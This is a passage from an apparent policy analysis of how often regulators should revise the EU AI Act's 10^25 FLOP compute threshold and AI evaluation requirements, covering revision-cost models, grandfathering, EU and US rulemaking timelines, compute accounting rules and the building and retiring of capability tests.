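Parisi and colleagues extend their model to let lawmakers learn from putting a law into effect. If applying the new threshold were the only way to find out whether it works, regulators would learn nothing by waiting, and in the example they should revise at once. A second extension adds political impatience. If legislators count next year's costs and benefits at half their value, the harm prevented in the first year has to exceed 0.75 before they will revise now, because they bear the cost immediately and receive most of the benefit later. Impatience could instead speed up a revision if politicians get credit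 on the day of adoption and leave the costs to their successors.

Regulators also gain more from waiting when a rule is more precise. *Real Options Theory for Law Makers* argues that delay lets lawmakers gather information in fast-moving fields, but that the delay should be shorter for less precise laws, because vague wording can adapt to unforeseen circumstances. A threshold such as 10^25 FLOP is very precise, so lawmakers have more to gain from waiting before they set it than before they adopt a vaguer duty to use state-of-the-art tests.

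According to Fagan and Khan's *Optimal Legal Moments and Stabilization Rules*, the argument for delay applies when lawmakers can't recover their costs, the situation is becoming clearer, the rule will be more valuable later, and its immediate benefits are small. A compute threshold meets the first condition, but whether it meets the others depends on what regulators are trying to learn. Another year of data adds little to what they know about the growth of training runs. It could do much more to settle whether training compute still tracks capability, now that developers rely more on reinforcement learning and inference.

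Their own model also includes the risk that a crisis comes before the rule. Lawmakers pay a fixed cost to adopt a protective rule, and the money is wasted if the crisis never happens. Waiting saves that money but leaves people unprotected and discourages them from preparing. When people choose and pay for their own precautions, the best date for the rule is earlier, because a rule expected soon makes those precautions more worthwhile. AI developers might likewise put off building a testing team if they expected a new requirement only in the distant future.

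### Developers who complied with the old rule

Firms that have already complied bear part of the cost of revision. Shavell (2008) argues in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering* that their past spending is a reason to change the law less often. Replacing a safeguard costs money, and the benefit is only the improvement over the existing one.

Suppose an accident would cause $700,000 of harm, and a firm's existing device keeps the chance of one at 7 percent. A new device costs $20,000 and would lower the chance to 5 percent. Keeping the old device means an expected harm of $49,000. Replacing it costs $20,000 and leaves an expected harm of $35,000, for a total of $55,000, so the firm should keep the old device. If the potential harm turns out to be $900,000 and a $22,000 device lowers the chance to 4 percent, the firm should replace the old device, because the total is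 $58,000 with the new device and $63,000 with the old one.

A newcomer has no old device, so it gains the full benefit of the new one. The best rule may therefore require newcomers to buy the new device while letting existing firms keep their old ones, which is called grandfathering. Where treating the two groups differently is impractical, Shavell thinks the law should stay the same until enough firms ought to switch devices. The result is again a long pause followed by a revision, even if the revision procedure itself costs almost nothing.

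He doubts that procedure alone could explain how stable laws are. If procedure were the only cost of revision, regulators would amend rules almost continuously, because small improvements in the behavior of a large population would easily outweigh it. His argument is weaker for a compute threshold that covers a few dozen models, because procedure could be a larger share of the total cost of revising it.

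The argument applies to lasting investments, which Shavell says include staff training and reporting systems. A developer that has built its records around one definition of training compute would have to rebuild them for another, even if the definitions differed only slightly. Precautions that a firm pays for again each time, such as inspections, give no reason for delay. Running a new test on the next model is closer to an inspection, although building the test may require a lasting investment.

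Adjustment costs also depend on the direction of the change. If the EU lowered its threshold, newly covered developers would have to set up testing and security, whereas raising it would let developers that fell below it stop some of the required work. Even a public-spirited regulator could therefore face a lower K for changes that relieve firms, and so make those changes sooner. Regulatory capture would also make relief come sooner, so comparing how quickly regulators loosen and tighten rules can't distinguish the two explanations unless the comparison accounts for compliance costs.

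Grandfathering also has drawbacks. US power plants built before 1970 were exempt from the stricter pollution standards for newer plants. Many were still operating when Shavell wrote, and they produced most of the air pollution from power generation. Owners could lose the exemption by making major modifications, which gave them a reason not to modernize. An exemption for existing AI models would raise a similar problem, because regulators would have to decide how much additional training turns an old model into a new one.

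Economists disagree about how often such exemptions are justified. Kaplow (2003), in *Transition Policy*, points out that almost every reform creates both gains and losses for people who made lasting decisions under the old law, and considers taxing the gains as well as compensating the losses. Earlier work by Kaplow and others argued that grandfathering is often harmful. Shavell replies that this is true only where firms pay for all the harm they cause, because those firms would replace their safeguards whenever doing so was worthwhile. Firms that only have to meet a standard lack that incentive.

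*Risk Aversion and the Desirability of Attenuated Legal Change* (Shavell, 2014) concludes that a new standard should usually stop short of the level that would otherwise be best, because firms generally can't buy insurance against legal change, which causes losses for many of them at once. In the threshold model, stopping 0.7 factors of ten short at each revision has the same effect as a one-year procedure. The regulator starts every cycle with a gap and has to revise more often.

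### When the model's assumptions fail

The model assumes that the regulator knows the right threshold. If the regulator's estimates instead miss at random, by half an order of magnitude on average in either direction, the yearly cost rises by roughly 0.25. The best interval between revisions stays at 1.45 years, because revising more often would only replace one random error with another.

Revising in the wrong direction is much worse. Suppose the regulator raises the threshold tenfold after 1.45 years to keep up with the largest training runs, when it should have lowered the threshold to track a fixed capability that takes a third as much compute to reach each year. The old threshold was about five times too high by then, and the new one is about fifty times too high. If harm grows with the square of the error, measured in orders of magnitude, the revision makes the yearly harm six times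 as large. While regulators still disagree about what the threshold is for, waiting to revise it can be more valuable than any simplification of the revision procedure.

The model also has a single decision-maker. Boettiger and colleagues make the same assumption, treating the manager as the sole owner of the fishery, but it does not fit one of their real examples, western Atlantic bluefin tuna, which many countries fish under a quota they negotiate together. The estimated population of that stock fell by 53.3 percent between 1982 and 1991, and the quota did not change. If one party to such a negotiation wants a higher number and another wants a lower one, no change satisfies both, however large the gap grows and however little the procedure costs.

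According to Awad (2022), in *Friendly Lobbying under Time Pressure*, legislators often disagree about how much waiting for better information is worth, so lobbyists who want a vote postponed must promise impatient legislators sufficiently precise information later. The length of a delay may therefore depend on the information lobbyists can offer as well as on the harm the old rule does.

Finally, the model takes K as given, but legislators choose many of the procedures that determine it, and political opposition can raise it. Rachel Augustine Potter studied more than 11,000 rules from 150 US federal bureaus. Agencies moved significantly more slowly when the president, Congress or the courts were more likely to oppose them, and the complexity of the rules did not explain the delay. An agency that waits for friendlier overseers can leave a rule unchanged for years and then revise it quickly,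 as if a high fixed cost had suddenly fallen.

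## The legal steps of a revision and how long they take

The time and cost of a revision depend first on the legal form of the rule. A US president can revise an executive order by signing a new one, whereas a US agency can spend years on a single regulation. Rules made by the quicker routes are generally easier for a court or a later government to undo.

### Delegated acts and guidelines in the EU

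Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the 10^25 FLOP threshold by delegated act "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. According to Recital 173, lawmakers delegated this power so that the rules could be adapted. The Commission decides when a change is necessary, and Article 51 sets no deadline for that decision.

*Article 97* sets out the procedure. Before adopting the act, the European Commission consults experts designated by each member state. They advise but have no veto. After adopting the act, the Commission notifies Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit. Both have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. An objection from either stops the act. If both say early that they won't object, the act can enter into force sooner.

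Only the objection period has a fixed length, so the total time depends mostly on how long the Commission takes to prepare the act. If training runs grow five-fold a year, the largest will grow about 1.5-fold in three months and 2.2-fold in six. A number that was right when adopted would still be fairly close when it began to apply.

Parliament or the Council can also revoke the Commission's power at any time, although acts already in force remain valid. If not revoked, the power lasts five years from 1 August 2024, then renews automatically unless either institution opposes renewal. The Commission therefore has a reason to avoid changes that either institution strongly dislikes, even when it expects no formal objection.

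The Commission can also issue guidelines on how it interprets the Act, including which computation counts toward the total. The objection procedure covers only delegated acts, so neither Parliament nor the Council can use it to veto guidelines. A clarified definition may be enough to settle whether a model close to the threshold exceeds it. But guidelines can't change the 10^25 threshold, and a court may interpret the Act differently.

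### A US rule with notice and comment

A US agency normally makes or amends a regulation through the notice-and-comment procedure of the Administrative Procedure Act. For an important rule, the steps are:

1. The agency gathers evidence and drafts a proposal.
2. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) reviews the draft, including its costs and benefits.
3. The agency publishes the proposal and invites public comments.
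4. It answers the comments that matter, revises the text and sends it to OMB again.
5. It publishes the final rule, which opponents can ask it to reconsider or challenge in court.

Much of the time in rulemaking passes before the agency publishes a proposal. *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* (Pierce, 2012) cites a study of 90 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules on toxic air pollutants, which took four years on average to reach a proposal and another year and a half to become final. Courts have rejected proposals that didn't foreshadow the final rule or disclose the data behind it, so agencies try to nearly finish a rule before proposing it.

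An agency that proposed a compute threshold would therefore have limited freedom to change the number later. The largest training runs would grow about 11-fold in the 18 months that EPA's air rules took to go from proposal to final rule. The agency could reduce the problem by asking for comments on several numbers or on a formula.

Review and litigation can add time. One worker-safety rule spent three years in White House review, according to the Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification*, an opinion piece that describes such cases as unrepresentative. Wagner, West and colleagues (2017) found in *Dynamic Rulemaking* that at least 22 percent of EPA's air rules led to petitions for reconsideration and 13 percent to appeals in court.

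The Administrative Procedure Act exempts rules on military and foreign affairs from notice and comment. Changing the export thresholds for computers has required a report to Congress first.

### Interim final rules, statutes and executive orders

An agency may skip the proposal if it has "good cause", meaning that prior comment would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. It can issue an interim final rule, which takes effect before comments arrive and can be changed afterward. It can also issue a direct final rule, which takes effect after a few months unless someone objects.

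Agencies often skip the proposal step. Wagner and colleagues cite figures from *Federal Rulemaking* (2012), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, showing that about 35 percent of major rules and 44 percent of other rules from 2003 to 2010 had no prior proposal. A court may set such a rule aside if it finds that the agency lacked good cause to skip this step. Courts have disagreed about how minor a change must be to qualify for the exception.

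If a statute sets a number and the legislature hasn't delegated the power to change it, only new legislation can change it. The AI Act took more than three years to pass, from a draft in April 2021 to the final text in June 2024. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a legal commentary, attributes the difficulty of passing it to disagreements over matters ranging from the Act's scope to its enforcement.

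Amending the Act went much faster. The Commission proposed the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) in November 2025, and the European Parliament and Council adopted it on 8 July 2026, less than eight months later. Their deadline was August, when duties for high-risk AI systems would otherwise have started to apply. Since the amendment postponed those duties, its speed is weak evidence of how quickly the EU could tighten a rule.

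An executive order needs no public comment or vote and can take effect as soon as the president signs it. It directs federal agencies, and it can impose duties on private companies only where the president has legal authority to do so. A later president can revoke it just as easily. President Trump revoked the 2023 order containing the 10^26 FLOP threshold on his first day in office in January 2025, less than 15 months after President Biden signed it.

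The table ranks the routes roughly from easiest to hardest, based on how many steps each involves and how many institutions can stop a change.

| Route | Time | Who can stop it | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order | Can apply on signature | Courts, if the president lacks authority | The next president can revoke it at once |
| Commission guidelines | No fixed period | No outside veto before publication | A court can reject the interpretation, and the Commission can rewrite it |
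| US interim final rule | No comment period before it applies | White House, courts | A court can set it aside for skipping prior comment |
| EU delegated act | Preparation, then usually three to six months | Parliament or the Council | Stays valid if they revoke the power, but a later delegated act can change it |
| US notice-and-comment rule | Often one to two years after the proposal, and four or more in total for major rules | White House, courts | Reversal normally requires the same procedure |
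| Amendment to a statute | From under eight months to over three years in the EU examples | Parliament or the Council in the EU; Congress or the president in the US | Only another statute can reverse it |

### The ossification thesis

Many US legal scholars think these procedures have made regulation far too slow. Donald Elliott, a former general counsel of EPA, called rulemaking "ossified" at a conference in 1990, and the law professor Thomas McGarity developed the argument in an article two years later. According to *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012), McGarity blamed requirements that courts, presidents and Congress had added since the mid-1970s.

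McGarity blamed courts most of all. Under hard-look review, judges demanded detailed explanations, strong reasons for departing from earlier decisions, and proof that the agency had considered alternatives. An agency that expected a lawsuit had to assemble an enormous record before issuing a rule. He argued that agencies therefore left some problems unregulated, took longer to write rules, abandoned proposals, and resorted to informal substitutes such as policy statements.

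This is the fixed-cost explanation applied to agencies. Pierce had speculated in the 1990s that an agency would rarely make rules if each one took five to ten years and tens of thousands of staff hours and had only a 50 percent chance of surviving in court. In the threshold model, that chance of failure doubles the average cost of a successful revision but lengthens the best interval between revisions by only about a quarter. The years of delay would do more harm than the risk of losing in court.

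Agencies often recover from losing in court. William Jordan examined 61 rules that the federal appeals court in Washington sent back to agencies between 1985 and 1995. In all but five cases, the agency eventually achieved at least part of what it had intended.

### Testing the thesis on 2,718 rules

Yackee and Yackee tested the ossification thesis at the US Department of the Interior, whose agencies regulate areas including endangered species, mining and national parks. They found 2,792 proposed rules and 2,718 final rules from 1950 to 1990, and compared the years up to 1975 with the supposedly ossified period that followed.

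The department made more rules in the later period. Its average yearly output rose by more than half, if we exclude 1950 to 1954, when it largely ignored the procedure. But the demand for rules had also changed. The Fish and Wildlife Service increased its output by over 170 percent, largely because Congress had passed the Endangered Species Act. The Bureau of Indian Affairs received less attention from Congress and proposed 28 percent fewer rules. More burdensome procedures could therefore have kept output below what it would otherwise have been, even though the total rose.

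Agencies didn't abandon many more proposals in the later period either. They completed nearly 88 percent of them, down from nearly 89 percent in the earlier period. As the researchers acknowledge, those figures exclude any rule that an agency never proposed because it expected trouble.

The results on speed support McGarity better. Before 1976, about 80 percent of the proposals that became rules did so within 200 days, and 90 percent within a year. Afterwards, only about 40 percent did so within 200 days and 65 percent within a year, and reaching 90 percent took roughly two years. The researchers don't consider this ossification, because only 17 rules took five years or more, but an extra year would still matter for a compute threshold.

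Some of the extra time went into explaining the rules. The average final rule from the National Park Service grew from 849 words to 4,014. In 1959 the agency dealt with all public comments on a rule in one sentence, whereas in 1986 it wrote nearly 6,000 words summarizing and answering comments on a rule about structures and signs in one Washington park. The longer procedure made it easier for outsiders to understand and challenge what the agency was doing.

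Other studies have tested how particular procedures affect the time a rule takes. Yackee and Yackee (2010), in *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance*, covered all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006. They found that procedural constraints might speed rules up, though the effect could fade or reverse as proposals aged. Any speedup may occur because agencies put more effort into rules that attract such scrutiny. Jotwell, a site where law professors review new scholarship, describes a 1992 study of 150 EPA rules that found almost no association between OMB review and the time a rule took.

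The evidence from state governments is similar. Yackee and Yackee (2025), in *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states*, surveyed 1,460 state agency leaders, and the results suggest that these agencies still issue many rules.

### Why the studies disagree

Pierce, who says he is not a neutral observer, replied that the 2012 study had tested the wrong claim. He conceded that he and others had often stated the thesis too broadly. In his view, ossification affects only high-stakes, controversial rules, about a hundred a year, which the White House classes as economically significant. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Rulemaking Process*, agencies issue more than 3,000 final rules a year, so an average over all rules is a poor measure of what happens to these.

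He also objected that the researchers counted time only from the proposal. If the Interior Department's rules had followed the pattern of EPA's air rules, two years after the proposal would mean more than seven years in total. That figure probably overstates the delay, because most of the department's rules needed less technical preparation than a pollution standard.

Studies that measure from an earlier starting point and look at larger rules find longer times. In 2009, GAO reviewed 139 major rules to identify the requirements they triggered. It also estimated how long 16 case-study rules took, but warned that its information was limited. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) reports figures from the advocacy group Public Citizen.

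| Study | Rules | Start of the clock | Time to the final rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yackee and Yackee | Interior Department, 1976–1990 | Proposal | 65 percent within one year, 90 percent within about two |
| Public Citizen, via Legal Planet | Economically significant rules | First listing in the regulatory agenda | About 2.5 years on average, almost 4 at EPA |
| GAO | 16 case studies | Start of the rulemaking | About 4 years on average, ranging from 1 to nearly 14 |
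| EPA air rules, via Pierce | 90 rules | Start of work on the rule | About 5.5 years on average |

The averages also vary widely between agencies. According to a letter to OMB's director from Representative Edolphus Towns (2009), GAO's average was about one year at the Securities and Exchange Commission, five and a half at EPA and seven at the Food and Drug Administration. The Securities and Exchange Commission was the only agency in GAO's group exempt from the executive order on White House review. It also regulates different matters, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to that review.

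Politics also affects how long the same formal procedure takes. *A Race for the Regs* finds that from 1997 to 2014, agencies finished rules faster when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency, and faster still when Congress had set a deadline.

A US rule that imposed costly testing on AI developers would probably be as controversial as the rules Pierce describes, so four years is a better estimate for a first rule than the Interior Department's one or two. In that time, the largest training runs would grow 625-fold.

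Expensive procedures may also lead agencies to write larger rules. *Fewer Yet Larger Regulations* (Febrizio, 2022) suggests that US agencies are issuing fewer rules partly because they combine related actions into bigger ones. The fixed-cost explanation predicts this pattern, although Febrizio describes the evidence for ossification as mixed.

### Amending an existing rule

Most of this debate concerns how long it takes to make a rule, but updating a standard means changing an existing rule. Wagner, West and colleagues, including McGarity, tracked 183 rules after EPA, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and the Federal Communications Commission issued them. The agencies had revised 73 percent of the rules at least once and made 462 revisions, about 2.5 per rule. EPA had revised nearly 90 percent of its rules, and the other two agencies had each revised slightly more than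 half of theirs.

Only a third of the revisions went through formal notice and comment. Many revisions were trivial, such as OSHA's correction of "of" to "or" in a table. But OSHA also used a correction to change "should" to "shall" in a rule on concrete construction, which apparently made a voluntary standard compulsory. The count therefore shows that agencies can amend rules often, but it doesn't measure how quickly they fix the provisions that matter most.

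EPA's rules on testing chemicals are the closest precedent for an AI evaluation requirement. EPA revised every one of them at least once. In 73 percent of those revisions, it negotiated the change informally with manufacturers and published it later. One such change approved a single six-hour exposure with three sampling times in a genetic test on mice. Regulators could keep AI tests current in a similar way. However, EPA generally published only the new wording, without explaining what had changed or why, and if AI regulators did the same, outsiders would struggle to tell whether a revision had improved a test or made it easier.

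US law requires the same notice and comment to amend a rule as to make one. But Wagner and colleagues point out that in practice agencies can make some amendments without long analysis, White House review or much risk of a lawsuit. Even when an amendment needs the full procedure, the agency already has a legal text and a body of evidence, and companies already know the rule. The time a first rule takes is therefore a poor estimate of how long each later revision will take.

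Those savings are smaller for changes to the number in a compute threshold. Replacing 10^25 with 10^26 changes a single digit, but it would have exempted nearly all the models that Epoch AI placed above the EU threshold in mid-2025. A US agency could hardly call such a change minor, though the agency might be able to clarify how developers count FLOP without first seeking public comment. The EU procedure for a delegated act is the same whatever the size of the change.

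## The technical work a new number or test requires

Before any of these procedures can produce a better rule, someone has to work out what that rule should be. For a compute threshold, that means deciding which operations count, estimating how many each developer has used, and finding out how dangerous models of a given size are. For an evaluation requirement, it means building a test that measures a real danger and replacing it once it stops being informative.

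### Which operations count

Heim and Koessler noted in 2024 that there was no standard method for measuring training compute. The European Commission set one for the EU in July 2025 in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Developers must generally count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities. For example, a developer that generates 100 private samples of synthetic data and trains on the best ten must count the computation used to generate all 100.

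The Commission lets developers leave out synthetic data that anyone can access, model testing, experiments whose only result was what the staff learned, and the training of the larger "teacher" model used in distillation.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue for a much broader count. They propose seven principles:

1. Count all the computation and money that a developer spends on the way to the final system.
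2. Leave out open resources that already existed and that the developer obtained for free.
3. Leave out work that only reduces risks to society, such as filtering child abuse material from training data.
4. Accept reasonable estimates where exact figures are unavailable.
5. Require an itemized report that auditors can check.
6. Set separate thresholds for cost and compute, either of which triggers the duties.
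7. Update the thresholds and the counting rules regularly, for example every three or six months.

The first principle is mainly aimed at distillation. Casper and colleagues point to DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted $6 million budget leaves out the training of R1, a stronger model that helped train it. The second principle creates a loophole, because a developer could openly release a half-finished model and build on it without counting the earlier work. Casper and colleagues suggest regulators might still count anything the same developer released within about the previous six months.

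Separate thresholds for cost and compute make evasion harder because one can be high while the other is low. For example, machine-generated training data is cheap but takes a lot of compute, while human-written data is expensive and takes none.

The third principle is the hardest to apply. Erben and colleagues advise against exempting safety training, because it can also make a model more capable and the two effects are hard to separate. Casper and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and would require developers to justify each exemption in the itemized report.

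People on both sides of this debate have a stake in it. Heim and Koessler recommend the counting method of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Casper and colleagues criticize the Forum's rules for leaving out teacher models. Schreier works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation and funds his two co-authors.

### One model, four totals

Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, this takes 6.0 × 10^24 FLOP, and fine-tuning adds 1.0 × 10^24. Part of the training data is private text generated by a teacher model with 200 billion parameters. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, so generating 5 trillion tokens took 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer had earlier used 6.0 × 10^24 FLOP to train the teacher model and 1.5 × 10^24 on an abandoned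 run.

| Computation | FLOP | Heim and Koessler | Erben and colleagues | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 6.0 × 10^24 | Counted | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Fine-tuning | 1.0 × 10^24 | – | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Writing private data | 2.0 × 10^24 | – | – | Counted | Counted |
| Abandoned run | 1.5 × 10^24 | – | – | – | Counted |
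| Training the teacher | 6.0 × 10^24 | – | – | – | Counted |
| Total | | 6.0 × 10^24 | 7.0 × 10^24 | 9.0 × 10^24 | 1.65 × 10^25 |

The model is below the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the Commission's count. Adding either the abandoned run or the teacher's training would put it above. For this developer, adopting the count that Casper and colleagues want would have the same effect as keeping the Commission's count and lowering the threshold to about 5.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

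The Commission also accepts estimates with an error of up to 30 percent, so if the reported total is 9.0 × 10^24, the actual total could be between 6.3 × 10^24 and 1.17 × 10^25.

The best argument for leaving out the teacher is that, according to Erben and colleagues, it is exceptionally difficult to measure how much of its training compute improves the data it produces. If one teacher generated data for ten models, a full count would also add the same 6.0 × 10^24 FLOP to each of them. But if the teacher is left out, neither model in the example would trigger the duties, because each is below the threshold on its own, even though the developer used more than 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP on the pair. The Commission's draft had counted teachers. Including them matters less when the teacher is above the threshold and on the EU market, because the regulator then already knows about it.

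Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model, for example by fine-tuning it, generally becomes responsible for the new version if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. According to Erben and colleagues, DeepSeek used about 20 percent of R1's training compute to teach the model to reason, or about a quarter of what it used for the first stage. Another company could therefore have turned the basic model into a reasoning model without reaching the one-third threshold.

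### Estimating undisclosed compute

A regulator also has to check the totals that developers report. Erben and colleagues would require every developer to estimate its compute twice, once from its hardware records and once from the size of the model and its data. The official figure would be the geometric mean of the two estimates (the square root of their product). The estimates differ by a factor of 1.4 on average, which puts the geometric mean within a factor of about 1.2 of each. If the two estimates differed by much more, the regulator would have reason to investigate.

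Finding an unreported training run is harder. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators keep a database of large computing clusters, protect whistleblowers, and make cloud providers identify their biggest customers, as banks do under money-laundering rules. They doubt that the AI Act gives regulators the authority to demand data from cloud providers. Hardware records also have gaps. When several programs share a chip, current tools can't measure how much of its work was for each one. A developer that uses another company's model over the internet also has no records of that company's chips.

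Regulators could also look for models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. Epoch AI has a method for estimating a model's compute from its benchmark scores, but given the method's average error, an estimate of 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP corresponds to a range of about 4 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^25. Because the method assumes that compute predicts performance, its estimates can't help a regulator decide whether that is still true.

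### From compute to risk

To decide where to set the threshold, a regulator needs evidence on how the danger changes with compute, which even perfect accounting wouldn't provide. Erben and colleagues describe the relationship between capabilities and systemic risk as poorly understood.

Erben and colleagues give an example of a model improving with very little extra compute. The Allen Institute for AI trained Tülu 405B, an openly documented model, to prefer the answers that another model had rated as more useful. This took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, compared with about 4 × 10^25 for the original training, and raised the model's average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. The gain is small, but Erben and colleagues warn that such techniques can greatly improve specific abilities, including ones that matter for systemic risk.

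The evidence also goes out of date quickly. In 2024, Heim and Koessler thought fine-tuning could be left out, partly because it took little compute. In the cases they knew of, apart from one small robotics model, it took at most about 14 percent of the compute used in the main run. Within a year, DeepSeek used a much larger share for fine-tuning. Erben and colleagues admit that their own recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier.

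The most direct way to get better evidence would be to train models of several sizes with the same methods, test each for dangerous abilities, and then repeat the training with one factor changed. At 2024 chip rental prices, five runs of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $35 million, and five runs of 10^26 FLOP about $350 million. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators set aside resources for a few targeted experiments. Smaller runs would be much cheaper, but a regulator would then have to assume that the results hold for frontier models.

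### Building a test and retiring it

An evaluation requirement avoids some of these problems by measuring what a model can do, but someone has to build the test. For automated hacking, testers would first decide which attacks worry them and which skills those attacks take. They would then write tasks that require those skills and keep the solutions out of any data a developer might train on.

A score means little without a human comparison. If a model completes 60 percent of the tasks, the regulator needs to know whether novices complete 10 percent or 70 percent in the same time. The test also has to be related to the danger. Testers can check this by seeing whether people who do well on the test can also carry out a realistic attack in a safe environment, and whether access to the model helps people who otherwise couldn't. Testers must also make a serious effort to get the model to perform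 well, since a capable model can look harmless when they prompt it badly.

Scores can rise faster than the ability that a test is supposed to measure. Erben and colleagues give the example of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Models once needed about 34 billion parameters to answer 80 percent correctly. Researchers then fine-tuned a model with 1.3 billion parameters on specially made data, using about 2 percent of its original training compute, and its score rose from 45 to 68 percent. A model with 125 million parameters reached 63 percent. Small models like these still seem to lack the flexible reasoning of larger ones, so a regulator who relied on GSM8K alone would have overestimated them.

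Once the best models all score near the maximum, a test can no longer distinguish between them. It may still help clear weaker models, because a model that fails an easy hacking test is unlikely to manage a difficult attack. But it can't measure how much more the strongest models can do, so the regulator has to write a harder test or assume the danger is present and require safeguards.

A rough calculation shows how soon that might happen. Suppose a test can distinguish between models across a hundredfold range of effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms). If training compute grows fivefold and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and frontier models pass through the whole range in about 20 months. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, it takes about 16 months. A new training technique worth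 a 5- to 20-fold increase in compute would use up between a third and two-thirds of the range at once, measured on a logarithmic scale.

Reviews twice a year, as Erben and colleagues propose for the compute threshold, would catch an exhausted test within six months, while reviews every two years could leave it in use for up to two years. The EU has not committed to either schedule. The European Commission promises to review its guidelines as soon as necessary. Developers can use the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose models to show that they meet the Act's duties, including the duty to evaluate. Article 56 of the Act requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate reviews of such codes "as appropriate", particularly as new standards emerge, but sets no schedule.

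This lets the AI Office act quickly or wait. Some of the work since the Code's adoption has gone into explaining the existing text. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published in October 2026, explains how to interpret the Code's rules about who in a company is responsible for systemic risk. According to the guidelines, outside evaluators may at first use inconsistent methods, in which case the AI Office would work on a common approach.

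### Why the European standards were late

The EU's experience with standards for high-risk AI systems gives some idea of how long it takes to agree on technical detail. These systems include software for recruitment, credit decisions and medical devices. The standards don't cover the duties for the most powerful general-purpose models. A standard becomes "harmonised" when the Commission requests it, checks it and cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard is then legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

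Two private European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write the standards through JTC 21, a joint committee they set up in 2021. Its members come from industry, universities and civil society. The duties that the standards explain were due to apply in August 2026 for most high-risk systems and in August 2027 for those built into regulated products. But in October 2025 the two bodies were aiming to finish the standards only in the last quarter of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025).

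Even that target required exceptional measures. The bodies asked for a small group of experts to finish the six most delayed drafts. They also agreed to skip the final vote on any standard that did well in public consultation, and to address the comments in its next version. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned that the changes could undermine consensus. Addressing the comments later also moves part of the work, and its cost, from the first version to the first revision.

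The newsletter adamleonsmith attributes the delay to the complexity of the standards, a tight timetable and the standards bodies' limited resources. JTC 21 is one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory, which makes consensus slow, and some of the Act's requirements had no equivalent in existing international work. Most of these difficulties would exist even if no company wanted a delay, so they fit the fixed-cost explanation. They don't rule out the possibility that companies are deliberately delaying the standards, since a large committee gives them many opportunities to slow a draft down.

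CEN and CENELEC adopted the first standard, EN 18286 on quality management, on 12 July 2026, and the Commission's citation took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. Public consultation on the standard had been due to start within weeks of the October 2025 decision, so the last steps took most of a year even with a complete draft and an accelerated procedure. A test written into such a standard could lose more than half of its 16 to 20 months before companies could rely on it. Other standards were further behind, and the one on logging was still a draft in July 2026.

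By then lawmakers had abandoned the original timetable, and the Digital Omnibus moved the duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, delays of 16 and 12 months. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that these dates are fixed. The Commission had instead proposed tying them to the availability of standards and other support.

The pressure for speed may also conflict with demands for openness. In November 2026 the European Ombudswoman asked the Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

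### Which costs fall with experience

Some of this work takes about the same effort for every revision. Even for a small change to the EU threshold, the Commission would have to estimate the compute of every model near the old and new numbers. A larger change would bring more models into the analysis, but the methods and most of the staff would be the same. The effort of agreeing on counting rules also depends little on the size of the change, and the Commission doesn't have to do this again until a new training method makes the rules unsuitable.

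Other costs recur even when the rule stays the same. To find out whether a revision is due, regulators have to keep up with frontier AI development, check developers' reports and replace tests that are no longer informative. An office that stops this work to save money will pay more when it revises the rule, because it will have to reconstruct what happened in the meantime.

Better data should make compute much easier to estimate. With the itemized reports that Casper and colleagues propose, a regulator could look up figures that outsiders now infer from benchmark scores. Permanent staff could also reuse testing software and earlier results instead of commissioning each study from scratch. In its Digital Omnibus proposal, the Commission estimated that it would need 53 full-time posts, 15 of which it could fill by moving existing staff. Those posts were for overseeing additional AI systems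 and running a testing environment for companies, so they may do little to speed up revisions of the threshold.

If experience halved the total cost of a revision, the best interval between revisions in the earlier model would shorten by only about a fifth. The savings are unlikely to extend to every kind of work. Evidence linking compute to risk becomes less useful whenever developers change how they train models. Comparisons with human performance may even become more expensive, because a test hard enough for the best models needs experts who can solve it, and fewer people can as tests get harder.

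## Capture and political incentives

The fixed-cost explanation assumes that regulators would revise a rule sooner if the cost of revision were lower. The rival explanation attributes the delay to people who benefit from the old rule, or who will agree to a new one only in return for something else. Economists and political scientists developed this explanation while studying oil quotas, tariffs and health insurance. Some of their theories predict that regulators will favor industry, while others predict deadlock even if no company lobbies.

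### What industries want from regulators

Stigler made the best-known argument in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), where he claimed that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves and that it operates mainly for their benefit. Governments can use their power to coerce, which no company has, to pay subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back rival products or enforce prices.

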